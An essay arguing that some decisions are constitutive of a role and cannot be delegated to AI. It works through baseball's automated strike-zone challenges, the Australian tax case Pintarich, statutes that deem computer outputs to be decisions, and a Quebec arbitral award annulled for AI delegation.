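# Decisions That Cannot Be Delegated to AI Because Deciding Is the Work of the Role

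## The argument that some decisions belong to a role

Many positions in law, medicine and business carry the power to decide something for other people. A judge rules on a claim, a doctor chooses a treatment, and a board of directors votes to sell a company. AI systems can now answer many of the same questions. Much of the debate over whether to let them concerns how often they are right and who is liable when they are wrong. Another argument concerns the role itself, meaning a position defined by shared rules, with powers and duties that a person has only while holding it. Some roles may consist partly in making certain judgments. If so, a system that makes the judgment leaves that part of the role's work undone, however good its answer is.

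Suppose the organisers of a short-story prize announce that a well-known novelist will judge it, and two hundred people send in stories. The novelist is busy, runs the entries through a program that ranks them, and signs the ranking without reading any of the stories. Even if the program chose the same winner the novelist would have chosen, an entrant who found out could fairly complain that the novelist never judged the prize.

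### The premises

The argument behind that complaint has six steps:

1. Some roles exist so that their holder will judge certain matters.
2. An output is the role's decision only if the holder has judged the matter.
3. A holder who merely passes on a system's answer has not judged the matter.
4. So when a holder does this, the role's function has lapsed. Nobody has automated it.
5. The function is worth keeping.
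6. So the holder should not pass on a system's answer as the role's decision.

Step 1 covers only some roles. It doesn't cover a bookkeeper, for example, whose job is to get the accounts right, because it doesn't matter whether a person or a spreadsheet does the adding. Step 2 is the constitutive claim that the role holder's judgment is part of what makes an output the role's decision at all.

Step 3 depends on the difference between delegation and assistance. Delegation lets another person or a system settle the question, while assistance leaves the holder of the role to settle it with help from research, drafts or advice. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), an index of how much work people could hand to AI agents, describes delegation as "a change of owner". A novelist who used the program to catch plagiarised entries, and then read the rest, would still own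 the decision. A novelist who only signs is a nominal decider, a person who approves a decision without having judged the matter.

Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because people often form judgments on trust. A novelist who had tried the program on ten past prizes and found that it matched their taste would have judged that the program is reliable. The defender can answer that the entrants expected the novelist to judge their stories, not some software. That seems right for the prize as described, but it is harder to say if the novelist reads the top three stories, or reads the program's reasons and finds them persuasive. Step 3 is most secure when the holder of the role would have signed whatever the program produced.

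The argument needs step 5, which is easy to leave out because the word "lapsed" already sounds like a loss. Steps 1 to 4 can all be true of a role that people would be better off without. Until 1968 the Lord Chamberlain, an officer of the British royal household, judged which plays London theatres could stage. Parliament ended that function, and a defender of free expression would call that a gain.

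The argument also does not depend on the stronger claim that moral judgment as such cannot be delegated. Torrecilla Pinero defends that claim, maintaining that moral judgment is "constitutively personal and therefore non-delegable", and derives it from five axioms about what a person is. The argument from roles would apply even if the work were passed to another person. If the novelist had given the stories to a gifted niece, the niece might have judged them superbly, but the novelist would still not have judged them.

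### Rules that create the decisions they govern

Step 2 relies on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Some rules, such as speed limits, govern something people would do anyway, while others create the activity they govern. John Rawls illustrated the second kind with baseball in his 1955 essay "Two Concepts of Rules". Anyone can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood of a certain shape, but nobody can steal a base or strike out outside a game of baseball, because those acts exist only under its rules. Rawls contrasted such rules with rules of thumb, which sum up past experience and which a sensible person drops when they fit a case badly. John Searle later introduced the usual names, regulative for rules like speed limits and constitutive for rules that create an activity, and gave constitutive rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C". *Let 'em Play*, an essay on rules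 in sport and law, applies the distinction to an umpire's call of "ball", which is not a penalty because a pitcher who misses the strike zone has committed no infraction.

Decisions made in a role work the same way. A law student may write a better opinion on a pending case than the one the court eventually issues, but the student will not have decided the case.

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin called one class of utterances "verdictives", after the verdicts of juries, arbitrators and umpires. A verdictive is a finding, on fact or value, about something that is hard to be certain of. Some verdictives are unofficial, such as a guess at a stranger's age, but a jury's official finding makes someone a convicted felon, and an umpire's call makes the batsman out. Yet Austin wrote that the call "still purports to be correct or incorrect", so a batsman can be out even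 though the umpire was wrong.

Austin distinguished "verdictives", which are judgments that something is so, from "exercitives", which are decisions that something is to be so. Reaching a verdict or assessing damages is a verdictive, while passing sentence or awarding damages is an exercitive. Judges and arbitrators do both. Austin lists "diagnose" as a verdictive and "dismiss", "appoint" and "sentence" as exercitives.

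None of this quite establishes step 2. On Austin's account, the umpire's call takes effect "in virtue of an official position", so an umpire who wasn't watching and guessed has still put the batsman out. Constitutive rules show that the right person must speak, but leave open whether that person must also have thought. The defender has to find the answer in the rules of the particular role. Courts do sometimes strike down an official's decision because the official never considered the matter, which suggests that judging is a condition in at least some roles. But until a court strikes it down, such a decision is still a decision of some kind. Step 2 therefore has two versions, and the difference between them matters a great deal to the person affected. On the strong version, an output that nobody judged is not a decision at all, and on the weaker one it is a defective decision that stands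 until someone challenges it.

Under an old legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate), someone who holds a power on another's behalf may not pass it to a third party, because whoever granted the power chose that person to exercise it. Courts treat the maxim as a presumption that the terms of the grant can override, and the holder may still take advice. The maxim applies whether the third party is a gifted person or a program, so defenders of the argument can use it without a theory of what machines can or cannot think. Its support is limited, however, because whoever granted the power can also permit the delegation.

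### The equal-accuracy test

Objections to AI decisions often combine several complaints. One way to separate them is to suppose that the system decides exactly as well as the human, then ask whether anything is still lost (the equal-accuracy test). If nothing is lost, the complaint was that AI should not decide because it would decide worse, which is a capability claim. Such a claim may be true today and false in two years.

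In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) sorts decisions by their subject. Schneier writes that a patient would immediately choose a machine that was demonstrably better at diagnosing cancer from a test result, but that justice is "inherently a human quality". Keith Douglas, a reader who commented on the essay, asked what that phrase means. If it means that people are better at such questions, Douglas wrote, one should say so, and then be ready for someone to show that a system does better on an ethical matter. Sorting decisions into facts and values also doesn't identify the ones that belong to a role, because in a jury trial the jury decides whether the defendant fired the gun, which is as plain a question of fact as whether a tumour is malignant.

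The test alone does not isolate the constitutive claim, because it is also passed by the accountability claim that AI should not decide because someone must answer for the result. Alrawashdeh (2023) states the accountability claim clearly in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*: "The problem is not that computers will make morally worse decisions." The problem for Alrawashdeh is that a computer is not a moral agent, so nobody it harms can sensibly resent it or say that it wronged them. To separate the two claims, we must also suppose that a person has agreed in advance to answer in full for whatever the system decides. Alrawashdeh would allow computers to decide on roughly those terms. But if the novelist accepted all blame for the program's choice in the story prize, the entrants could still object that the novelist had not read their stories.

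The two claims also differ on which decisions matter most. Alrawashdeh distinguishes original decisions, such as making the rules of a sport, from derivative ones, which carry out somebody else's rules, and wants to keep computers away from the original kind. Under this distinction, referees and judges make derivative decisions. An argument from accountability may therefore allow judges' decisions to be delegated to computers, while a defender of the constitutive claim sees judging as close to the central case of a decision that cannot be delegated.

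Studies of AI and work tend to treat all of this as a matter of accountability. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate 18,796 task descriptions from a United States occupational database, and estimated that 35.2% of the world's working time is at least partly delegable to AI agents and 2.5% fully so. They separately record barriers to full delegation, including cases where "law, licence or liability requires a human to perform or sign". That describes many signatures fairly. But if the constitutive claim is right about a role, the judging is the task, so the requirement for a human is part of the task rather than a separate barrier to delegating it. A rating of technical feasibility that leaves out the judging is then a rating of a different task.

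Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, is the best-known source for the idea that some tasks should be off limits to computers, however capable they are. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that there are "some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). In a longer passage, reproduced in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes reach "correct" ones, but insists that they "ought not be given such tasks".

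That passes the equal-accuracy test, but it is not the constitutive claim, because Weizenbaum concedes that a computer can make a judicial decision, which a defender of step 2 has to deny. The same passage also relies on the point that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, a claim about capability that may stop being true. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, contains a different reason. There Weizenbaum opposes psychotherapy by machine even if it were to "cure" people, because it would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and compares it with lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders. This argument concerns what the practice does to people, and it would apply to a machine therapist whether or not therapy is a role in the relevant sense. Weizenbaum comes nearest to step 3 in another passage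 that Berry quotes, arguing that "judgment" is the wrong word for a computer's decision because logic alone determines the outcome.

The equal-accuracy test also has a weakness, because it needs a standard of accuracy. There is one for the tumour, but for the story prize, "exactly as well" can only mean that the program picks what the novelist would have picked. Predicting a decision is different from making it. For example, a pollster who knew for certain how someone would vote could not cast that person's vote.

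### The umpire and the strike zone

Baseball has recently run something close to an experiment on this point. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send the batter to first base. Major League Baseball's *Strike Zone*, a history of the definition, quotes the 1957 wording, in which a strike is "a legal pitch when so called by the umpire" that, among other possibilities, enters the zone without the batter swinging. This definition depends on both where the ball went and what the umpire called. An older text of the rules, reproduced in University of Minnesota Duluth's *Calling Balls and Strikes*, made the umpire's judgment on balls and strikes final.

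With each call, the umpire therefore judged an independent fact, the path of the ball, and settled what the pitch would count as. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a game called "scorer's discretion," in which the scorer has only the second task and the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that Hart accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that it turns adjudication into this game. Umpires were not playing it either, because a call could be wrong about the path of the ball, and a crowd could be right to boo it.

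An umpire who called a pitch at the knees was partly measuring and partly deciding where the strike zone ended. Defector's *What Is A Strike* (2026) points out that the rulebook puts the bottom of the zone at the "hollow beneath the kneecap" and the top at a midpoint between shoulders and trousers, and that reasonable people can disagree about where those are. *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, says it was even unclear whether the zone had two dimensions or three.

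In September 2025, a committee of six owners, four players and one umpire changed how balls and strikes would be called in 2026 (MLB, 2025). The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call by tapping their cap or helmet immediately, without help from the dugout. Twelve cameras track the ball, and a scoreboard graphic shows whether any part of it touched the strike zone. The system defines the zone as a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right.

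Players made 10,557 challenges over the first regular season and won 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players pick the calls they think are wrong, so this figure doesn't measure how often umpires err. In the 2025 spring trials, they challenged only 2.6% of called pitches, according to MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026).

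The tracking half of the job still seems to get done when cameras take over, because its purpose was to find out where the ball went, and cameras do that better. The settling half is more awkward for a defender of the constitutive claim. When a player challenges a call, the graphic now settles the matter as firmly as the umpire's call used to, because the league's rules make it final. A decision can therefore be final without human judgment, so a defender cannot base the case on the need for someone to end the argument.

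The league still had to use judgment in advance, when it chose which strike zone the cameras would measure. The rulebook's zone is a three-dimensional box, and the league tried a three-dimensional version first, but breaking balls nicked its edges and the strike calls became inconsistent. A flat zone at the front of the plate made strikes of slow curveballs that landed in the dirt, which MLB says nobody who watches baseball would accept. The league moved the zone to the middle of the plate, where the calls were closer to those umpires had traditionally made. Umpire Scorecards calls the new system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". The cameras could have measured a pitch against any of these zones, but no measurement could show which one to adopt.

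The umpire has also kept part of the old power to make a pitch a strike by calling it one. A wrong call stands if nobody challenges it, if the team has used up its challenges, or if the cameras fail to track the pitch. As a result, two pitches through the same spot can count differently in the third inning and the ninth.

The minor leagues had already tried machines that called every pitch, and the league's reasons for keeping the umpire belong to step 5. Full automation produced more walks and slower games. It would also have ended pitch framing, in which the catcher receives a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike, because framing works only on a human umpire. In a 2023 survey of players and coaches in the top minor league, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% wanted umpires alone and 16% wanted full automation. When fans at the 2025 spring games were asked to choose between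 full automation and continuing with human umpires, 69% chose full automation. These are preferences about a pastime, and a league can reasonably settle them by survey and committee, but it would be odd to settle the value of a judge that way.

As in baseball, the judgment in other roles needs to be split into its parts before we ask whether a machine may take it over. When the person in the role is trying to determine an independent fact, there is a strong case for using a more accurate instrument, and anyone who refuses it owes the people affected a reason. But if the person is settling something that no fact had already settled, the instrument can only be accurate about what that person would probably choose. Most of the important roles in law and medicine involve both kinds of judgment, often in a single decision.

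### The charge of circularity

Baseball also supplies the most damaging objection. If a machine cannot make an umpire's decision only because the rules define that decision as a human's, the rules can change, and in September 2025 they did. The organisers of the story prize could likewise announce that a program will choose next year's winner, and nobody who entered on those terms could complain that the novelist had not read the stories. Some legislatures have done much the same with deeming laws, under which a computer's output counts as the decision of a named official. On this view, the constitutive claim is true by definition and so worth very little.

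The objection is right that steps 1 to 4 describe a role as it stands and cannot show that it should stay that way. Rawls made a similar point when he denied that the theory of practices led to conservatism. He held that people may be as radical as they like, as long as they target the practice itself rather than a single action within it.

Even if the first four steps are true by definition, they still give a reason against covert delegation. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time has misunderstood what batting is. The batter may, however, campaign for a four-strike rule. Similarly, an official who is convinced that the software is better may press for a change in the law. Quietly signing what the software produces does not change the role, and it leaves the people affected believing that someone has considered their case when nobody has. If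 a legislature openly redefines the role, the argument depends entirely on step 5.

In that case, the defender must name a good that the function serves and show that it depends on the holder's judging. The argument would turn back into a capability claim if the good depended only on correct results, and would become an accountability claim if it depended only on having somebody to blame. For a doctor, the good might be the personal responsibility that comes with judging a patient's case, and for a criminal court, the dignity of the person it sentences. The defender must also show that the redefined role would not supply the good some other way, and that the good is worth the error, delay and expense that come with it. Lenta and Beck, who compare umpires with judges, observe that giving anyone the power to apply rules brings the possibility of error, bias and corruption.

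The two hundred people who entered the story prize wanted a writer they admire to read their work, and a program does not give them that even if it picks the same winner. The organisers would have to find out whether entrants would pay a higher fee for a reading by that writer.

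## A tax office letter that no official had decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office more than a million dollars, and received a letter in which the office agreed to accept much less. The officer responsible had not read the letter and had not decided to give up the difference. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether the office had nevertheless made a decision. The case directly tests step 2 of the argument in premises, which holds that an output is the role's decision only if the holder of the role has judged the matter.

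### How the letter came about

Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. By 10 November 2014 he owed A$1,156,787.72, about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart with authority to use the powers of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation.

The two men spoke by telephone in early December and understood what they had agreed differently. According to the trial judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), Pintarich remembered being told that if he could pay by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to take to his bank. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that the office wanted the tax paid in full while it continued to consider the interest.

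Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter dated 8 December 2014 and sent it without him seeing it. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. This was only about A$17,000 more than the tax alone. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter, and said in evidence that there were "hundreds of template letters around".

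The bank relied on the letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded A$344,604.90 within 14 days. A year later it waived part of the interest, conceding that it had "erroneously advised" him that his payment would clear the debt. It also pointed out that a statement it issued three days after the letter, and others it issued in January, showed interest still accruing.

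Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest in December 2014. Both sides accepted that, if so, the office had used up its power and could not decide the question again in 2016. So the outcome depended on whether the office had made any decision in December 2014.

### The majority's two-part test

The trial judge thought the letter left the interest open. All three appeal judges disagreed, and held that on its natural reading the payment would clear both the tax and the interest. Pintarich still lost, by two judges to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". Even if the letter looked like such a manifestation, nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano had not considered whether to waive it, partly because he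 mistakenly believed that he could not waive more than A$75,000 without a senior officer. No other official had considered the request either. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich should pay, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

This is the strong version of the constitutive claim. The majority held that the office had made no decision about the interest, rather than a defective one that might have stood until somebody challenged it.

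They took their test from *Semunigus*, an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed a decision and handed it to the registry staff, and further submissions from the applicant arrived later the same day. The court had to say whether the decision was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the only dispute was about the outward act. A test written for that dispute doesn't obviously settle whether there is a decision when the outward act is complete but nobody has done the thinking.

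The majority also had to deal with a case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach in Western Australia on the same day. A court held that the local council, by giving one of them a permit, had also decided to refuse the other, even if it never considered the refusal. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington replied that the polo case concerned a right of review and had unusual facts, and they accepted that the two-part test may not suit every issue. *Pintarich* is therefore narrower than a rule that every official decision requires someone to have thought about it.

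The majority did not say how much thought is enough. The trial judge had looked for "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", and the majority relied on that finding, but in their own words they required only a conclusion reached by a mental process. An officer who glances at a program's recommendation and clicks "approve" has arguably reached one. If so, the test excludes an officer who never considered the question but not a nominal decider, who at least meant to approve something. Celantano was not a nominal decider on the interest, because he thought the question was still open. The case therefore supports step 2 but has little bearing on step 3, the claim that a person who merely passes on a system's answer has not judged the matter.

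The majority's test concerns whether a decision was made, so the result also did not depend on the letter being a mistake. Even if Celantano had been inclined to waive exactly this much interest and would have done so the following week, there would still have been no decision on 8 December, because the letter went out before he had reached a conclusion.

The tax statute itself provides a good argument for the majority. Once interest has built up on an overdue debt, the Commissioner may waive it only if "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances make a waiver fair and reasonable. Parliament gave the power to somebody who would form a view. Nobody had formed one here, and it's not obvious that the public should lose more than A$300,000 because of a slip in a template.

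### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr, the third judge, agreed that officials usually reach a conclusion and then express it, but he did not accept that they must. He would ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether "the world at large" would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano's job was to deal with this request, he had the power to grant it, and he meant to send a letter about it. Pintarich had no notice that the letter was anything other than the result of his conversations with Celantano. On this test, it did not matter that the letter differed from what Celantano had intended.

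Kerr's test requires an official with real and apparent authority over the subject, and a recipient with no reason to suspect a mistake. Not every official-looking document therefore counts as a decision. Kerr suggested that people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. The statements of account came after the letter, so they bear more on whether Pintarich was wise to rely on it than on whether the office had made a decision when it sent it.

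Kerr argued that a decision can differ from what its maker intended, and used courts as an example. A court order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge meant, and courts have a "slip rule" for correcting such errors. Kerr thought Celantano's position was the same as if he had dictated a letter, got it back with a mistake, and signed it without checking.

These comparisons are persuasive, but they don't fully answer the majority's point. The judge and the dictating officer had each decided something and then expressed it badly, whereas Celantano had not decided anything about the interest. Kerr answered that the payment and the interest were intertwined. Celantano had the request to waive interest in front of him, and he dealt with it by putting it off and giving Pintarich time to pay the tax. Kerr found it artificial to treat one part of the letter as the office's decision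 and another part as no decision at all.

Kerr's main concern was that officials would be able to disown their own acts. An agency could send out something in the form of a decision and later "renounce" it with evidence of what its officer had been thinking. The recipient can read the letter but has no way of knowing what the officer thought. Kerr wrote that this would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law". The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters harder to rely on. They answered that such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often", and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion. Kerr doubted that it would be rare, given how far agencies now mix automated and human work. He also pointed out that the bank, which neither side had mentioned, might not have lent the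 money if it had known that the letter settled nothing.

Kerr agreed that the two-part test still describes what usually happens, but thought this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Several government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with people involved only on review, and he concluded that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

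This is the most quoted part of the dissent and probably the weakest. The spread of automated systems shows that agencies issue many outputs with no human thought behind them, but not that those outputs are decisions. A defender of the constitutive claim could describe the same trend as agencies deciding less and less. Kerr's argument about disowning letters is better because it would apply just as well to a letter typed by a careless clerk.

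The judges also never had to rule on a weaker version of step 2, under which the letter would have been a defective decision about the interest. Many official acts are legally invalid yet have practical effects until a court sets them aside. Lawyers call these purported decisions, and in some circumstances an authority may treat its own purported decision as void and decide again. The Deputy Commissioner could have argued that the letter was a purported decision with a serious legal flaw, but chose to argue that there had been no decision at all.

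In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what a decision is. Members of parliament took up the matter instead. Huggins reports that a senior tax official agreed before a Senate committee that the letter made the agency look bad, and promised to take steps to make its automatic letters reliable.

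### A requirement that protected the agency

People usually defend the constitutive claim on behalf of the people a decision affects. The entrants in the story prize complained that nobody had read their work, and they would have used the absence of judgment against the novelist. In *Pintarich*, the tax office used the absence of judgment against the taxpayer. Its officer had neither considered his request nor read the letter, and both failures helped the office. Pintarich still owed most of the interest, even though he had paid exactly what the letter specified.

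A defender of the claim can reply that whether the office made a decision is a separate question from who should bear the loss when an official letter is wrong. The law often holds people to what they appeared to promise, whatever they were thinking. Under the doctrine of estoppel, for example, a court may stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on to their detriment.

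The appeal judges asked Pintarich's lawyers whether they wanted to argue contract or estoppel. The lawyers then tried to add both grounds, but all three judges refused because the tax office would have run its case differently, and perhaps called other evidence, if Pintarich had raised them at the trial. Kerr remarked that the new grounds were "not without potential merit". So the Federal Court of Australia did not decide whether the letter could bind the office even if the office had made no decision, and some of the unfairness came from how Pintarich's lawyers had framed the case.

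That reply does not cover everyone, because a person has to prove reliance and loss to succeed in estoppel. Someone who receives a letter granting a licence, but has not yet spent anything because of it, would have little evidence of either. The agency could then take the licence back by showing that nobody had thought about whether to grant it.

Another repair would be to let the people affected, but not the agency, complain that nobody considered the matter. This is appealing because the duty to consider a case is owed mainly to the person whose case it is. But third parties may also have good reason to complain. If a council's software issued a factory permit that no official had looked at, the neighbours should be free to object that nobody had judged the matter. So the easiest rule to defend seems to be that anyone except the agency may rely on the agency's failure to consider the matter.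 But that rule gives up the strong version of step 2, because it allows the letter to bind the office as its decision although nobody had judged the matter. This is close to what Kerr wanted.

### Laws that deem a computer's output to be a decision

If every decision needed a mental process, an agency that let a program handle applications from start to finish would never decide any of them. Some legislatures have addressed this with deeming laws. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which governs the trading name register kept by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Under that section, ASIC may use computer programs, under its control, for almost any decision under the Act, and a decision made by the operation of such a program "is taken to be a decision made by ASIC" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

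Other Australian statutes work in much the same way:

| Statute | What a program may do | Who counts as the decider |
|---|---|---|
| Business Names Registration Act 2011, section 66 | Make decisions under the Act, except on internal review | ASIC |
| Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, section 6A | Make decisions under social security law | The Secretary of the department |
| Migration Act 1958, section 495A | Make decisions, exercise powers and comply with obligations under designated migration law | The Minister |

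The social security wording, reproduced in HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), is almost identical to section 66. Parliament added the migration provision in 2001, according to LSJ. Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014) describes it as the basis of the electronic visa system. Huggins cites a journalist who in July 2017 counted 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that allowed computers to make decisions.

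The wording of these laws leaves unclear whether they make a computer the decision-maker or only give its output legal effect. Section 66 refers to a decision "made by the operation of a computer program", as if the program had decided and the law had then attributed the decision to someone else. Under the migration provision, the Minister is taken to have made the decision. British social security law is more explicit, and allows a computer to make a decision as long as an official is responsible for operating it.

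Another part of the business names statute supports the view that deeming only attaches legal effects. A business that objects to one of ASIC's decisions can ask it for an internal review. If ASIC has not answered within 28 days, the business may give notice, and ASIC is then "taken to have refused" the application. ASIC has not judged the application by failing to answer it. Parliament gave the delay the legal consequences of a refusal so that the business could go to a tribunal without waiting any longer. Section 66 uses the same formula, so its wording cannot show that a program has judged anything either.

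The official reason for the formula is accountability. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the federal government's legislative drafters wrote for agencies that want new laws, requires a "natural person" to have ultimate responsibility for an automated decision. Laws usually meet this requirement by deeming the decision to be that person's. The note does not suggest that the person will have considered anything. It also allows the nominee to be an organisation with its own legal personality, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a natural person to be responsible.

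A deemed decision is still a real official decision. Official decisions exist only because rules create them, and section 66 fits Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", very well. If a program refuses to register a trading name, the applicant has been refused just as fully as if an official had done it. But Parliament cannot make it true that somebody considered the application. Where a deeming law applies, then, the strong version of step 2 fails, and a defender of the constitutive claim has to rely instead on step 5 and explain why the human judgment was worth keeping. That would be difficult for the task of checking whether a trading name is identical to one already on the register.

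A program's decision would be easier to challenge under some of ASIC's other powers. For instance, ASIC must keep a detail about a person confidential on request if it is "satisfied" that disclosure is not appropriate. Section 66 seems wide enough to let a program handle such a request, but it only makes the resulting decision ASIC's. It does not provide that ASIC is taken to have been satisfied of anything. A court could hold that treating the decision as ASIC's implies that ASIC was satisfied, or that the decision is open to challenge because nobody was.

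Kerr cited section 66 as a sign that the legal idea of a decision was changing. The opposite inference is at least as natural, because Parliament would hardly have needed the section if a program's output already counted as an agency's decision. OPC still advises that a system needs "express legislative authority" before it can make a decision under a statute. That doesn't prove that programs cannot decide, because an official often needs legal authority to delegate a power even to another person, who can decide.

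A deeming law protects citizens from the argument that defeated Pintarich. ASIC cannot answer a complaint about a refusal by saying that nobody made the decision. Section 66 also excludes ASIC's internal reviews, so a program may make the first decision but may not review it. A similar law would probably not have helped Pintarich himself, because section 66 covers only programs that an agency has arranged to use for making decisions, and the tax office had set up its program to fill in letters.

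Parliament voted in 2020 to repeal section 66 as part of a plan to merge business registers, but the repeal never took effect. In June 2026 the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Business Registries Stabilisation and Uplift) Act 2026* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) unwound much of that plan, and the section appears to remain in force.

### Australia's reform of automated decisions in 2026

Australia has individual provisions like these but no general statute on automated decisions by federal agencies. Pressure for one comes mainly from Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed debts from welfare recipients. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023 and called for a consistent legal framework. A public consultation ended in January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department was still considering such a framework that August, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*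 (2025). In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the work, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

The drafters' guidance of March 2026 treats decisions that need judgment differently from those that rest on objective criteria. Its examples of judgment include deciding whether someone is a fit and proper person, has made reasonable efforts, or is proposing something in the public interest. An agency that wants to automate such decisions should first take advice from the Attorney-General's Department. OPC also warns that Senate committees will check whether a system applies fixed criteria where an official should consider each case on its merits.

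Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) proposes going further. The private member's bill, introduced on 7 September 2026, would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, allow people to override high-risk ones, and give those affected a quick right of review. Chaney's main recent example is aged care, where she says an algorithm determined older people's funding for most of a year and no human could correct it. The government then allowed corrections, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect".

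The bill would also stop agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which listed the bill as still before parliament in September. The power to waive a taxpayer's interest where it is "appropriate to do so" seems to be such a judgment. But a ban on automating it might not have prevented the letter to Pintarich, because the tax office had given the request to Celantano rather than trying to automate the decision, and he thought he had not yet made it.

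## Arbitrators who let AI write the award

An arbitrator is a private person who settles a dispute because the parties have agreed, usually in a clause of an earlier contract, to accept that person's decision. Lawyers call the decision an award, and courts will enforce it, normally without asking whether it was right. A tax officer like Celantano gets his power from a statute, and taxpayers have no say in which officer handles their file. The parties to an arbitration usually pick the arbitrator themselves, much as the organisers of the story prize picked the novelist. That makes arbitration a promising case for the constitutive claim, but parties who are free to choose a person may also be free to choose a machine.

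### An award that cited imaginary cases

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because he found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

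Centre de Santé Osman, which houses and cares for adults, claimed C$1,225,000 from a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The two had signed agreements in August 2019, but the first resident arrived only in July 2022. Osman wanted payment for the time in between, when it had places ready. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, an association of such homes, Osman then had 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ filed one in August 2024.

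The parties picked Michel Jeanniot from a list of ten arbitrators. Osman and ARIHQ argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, because Quebec's Civil Code does not let people agree on their own limitation period, and the legal period for breach of contract is three years. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, Jeanniot held that the limit was valid and dismissed the claim as late. In his own reasoning he cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three court decisions belonged to real cases on unrelated subjects.

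Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. Sheehan rejected their argument about limitation periods, because a Quebec court may not annul an award merely for an error of law. He added that the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a clause giving a building contractor 120 days to notify a claim. That decision supported the result for which Jeanniot had cited nonexistent authorities, although another arbitrator had decided the same issue the other way.

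They succeeded on their other ground, that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. That arbitrator may well also find that the claim was late, so Osman may have gained only a decision by somebody who has considered its case.

### Why the arbitrator had to decide in person

Santé Québec pointed out that Quebec law does not include the use of AI among the grounds on which a court can annul an award. Sheehan agreed, but held that the parties' chosen procedure included a decision by their chosen arbitrator. Parties select an arbitrator for expertise, experience and availability, and are entitled to expect that this person will decide. This reason passes the equal-accuracy test, since the parties' choice has no effect if somebody else decides, even somebody just as good. The choice was limited in this case, because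 the parties had only ten names to pick from.

Sheehan also relied on the value of writing reasons. He quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Taken alone, that is a capability claim, because it would lose its force against a system that made fewer mistakes than a careful writer. But it helps with the hard case for step 3, where a person reads a system's reasons and finds them persuasive, because that person has skipped the writing that might have changed their mind.

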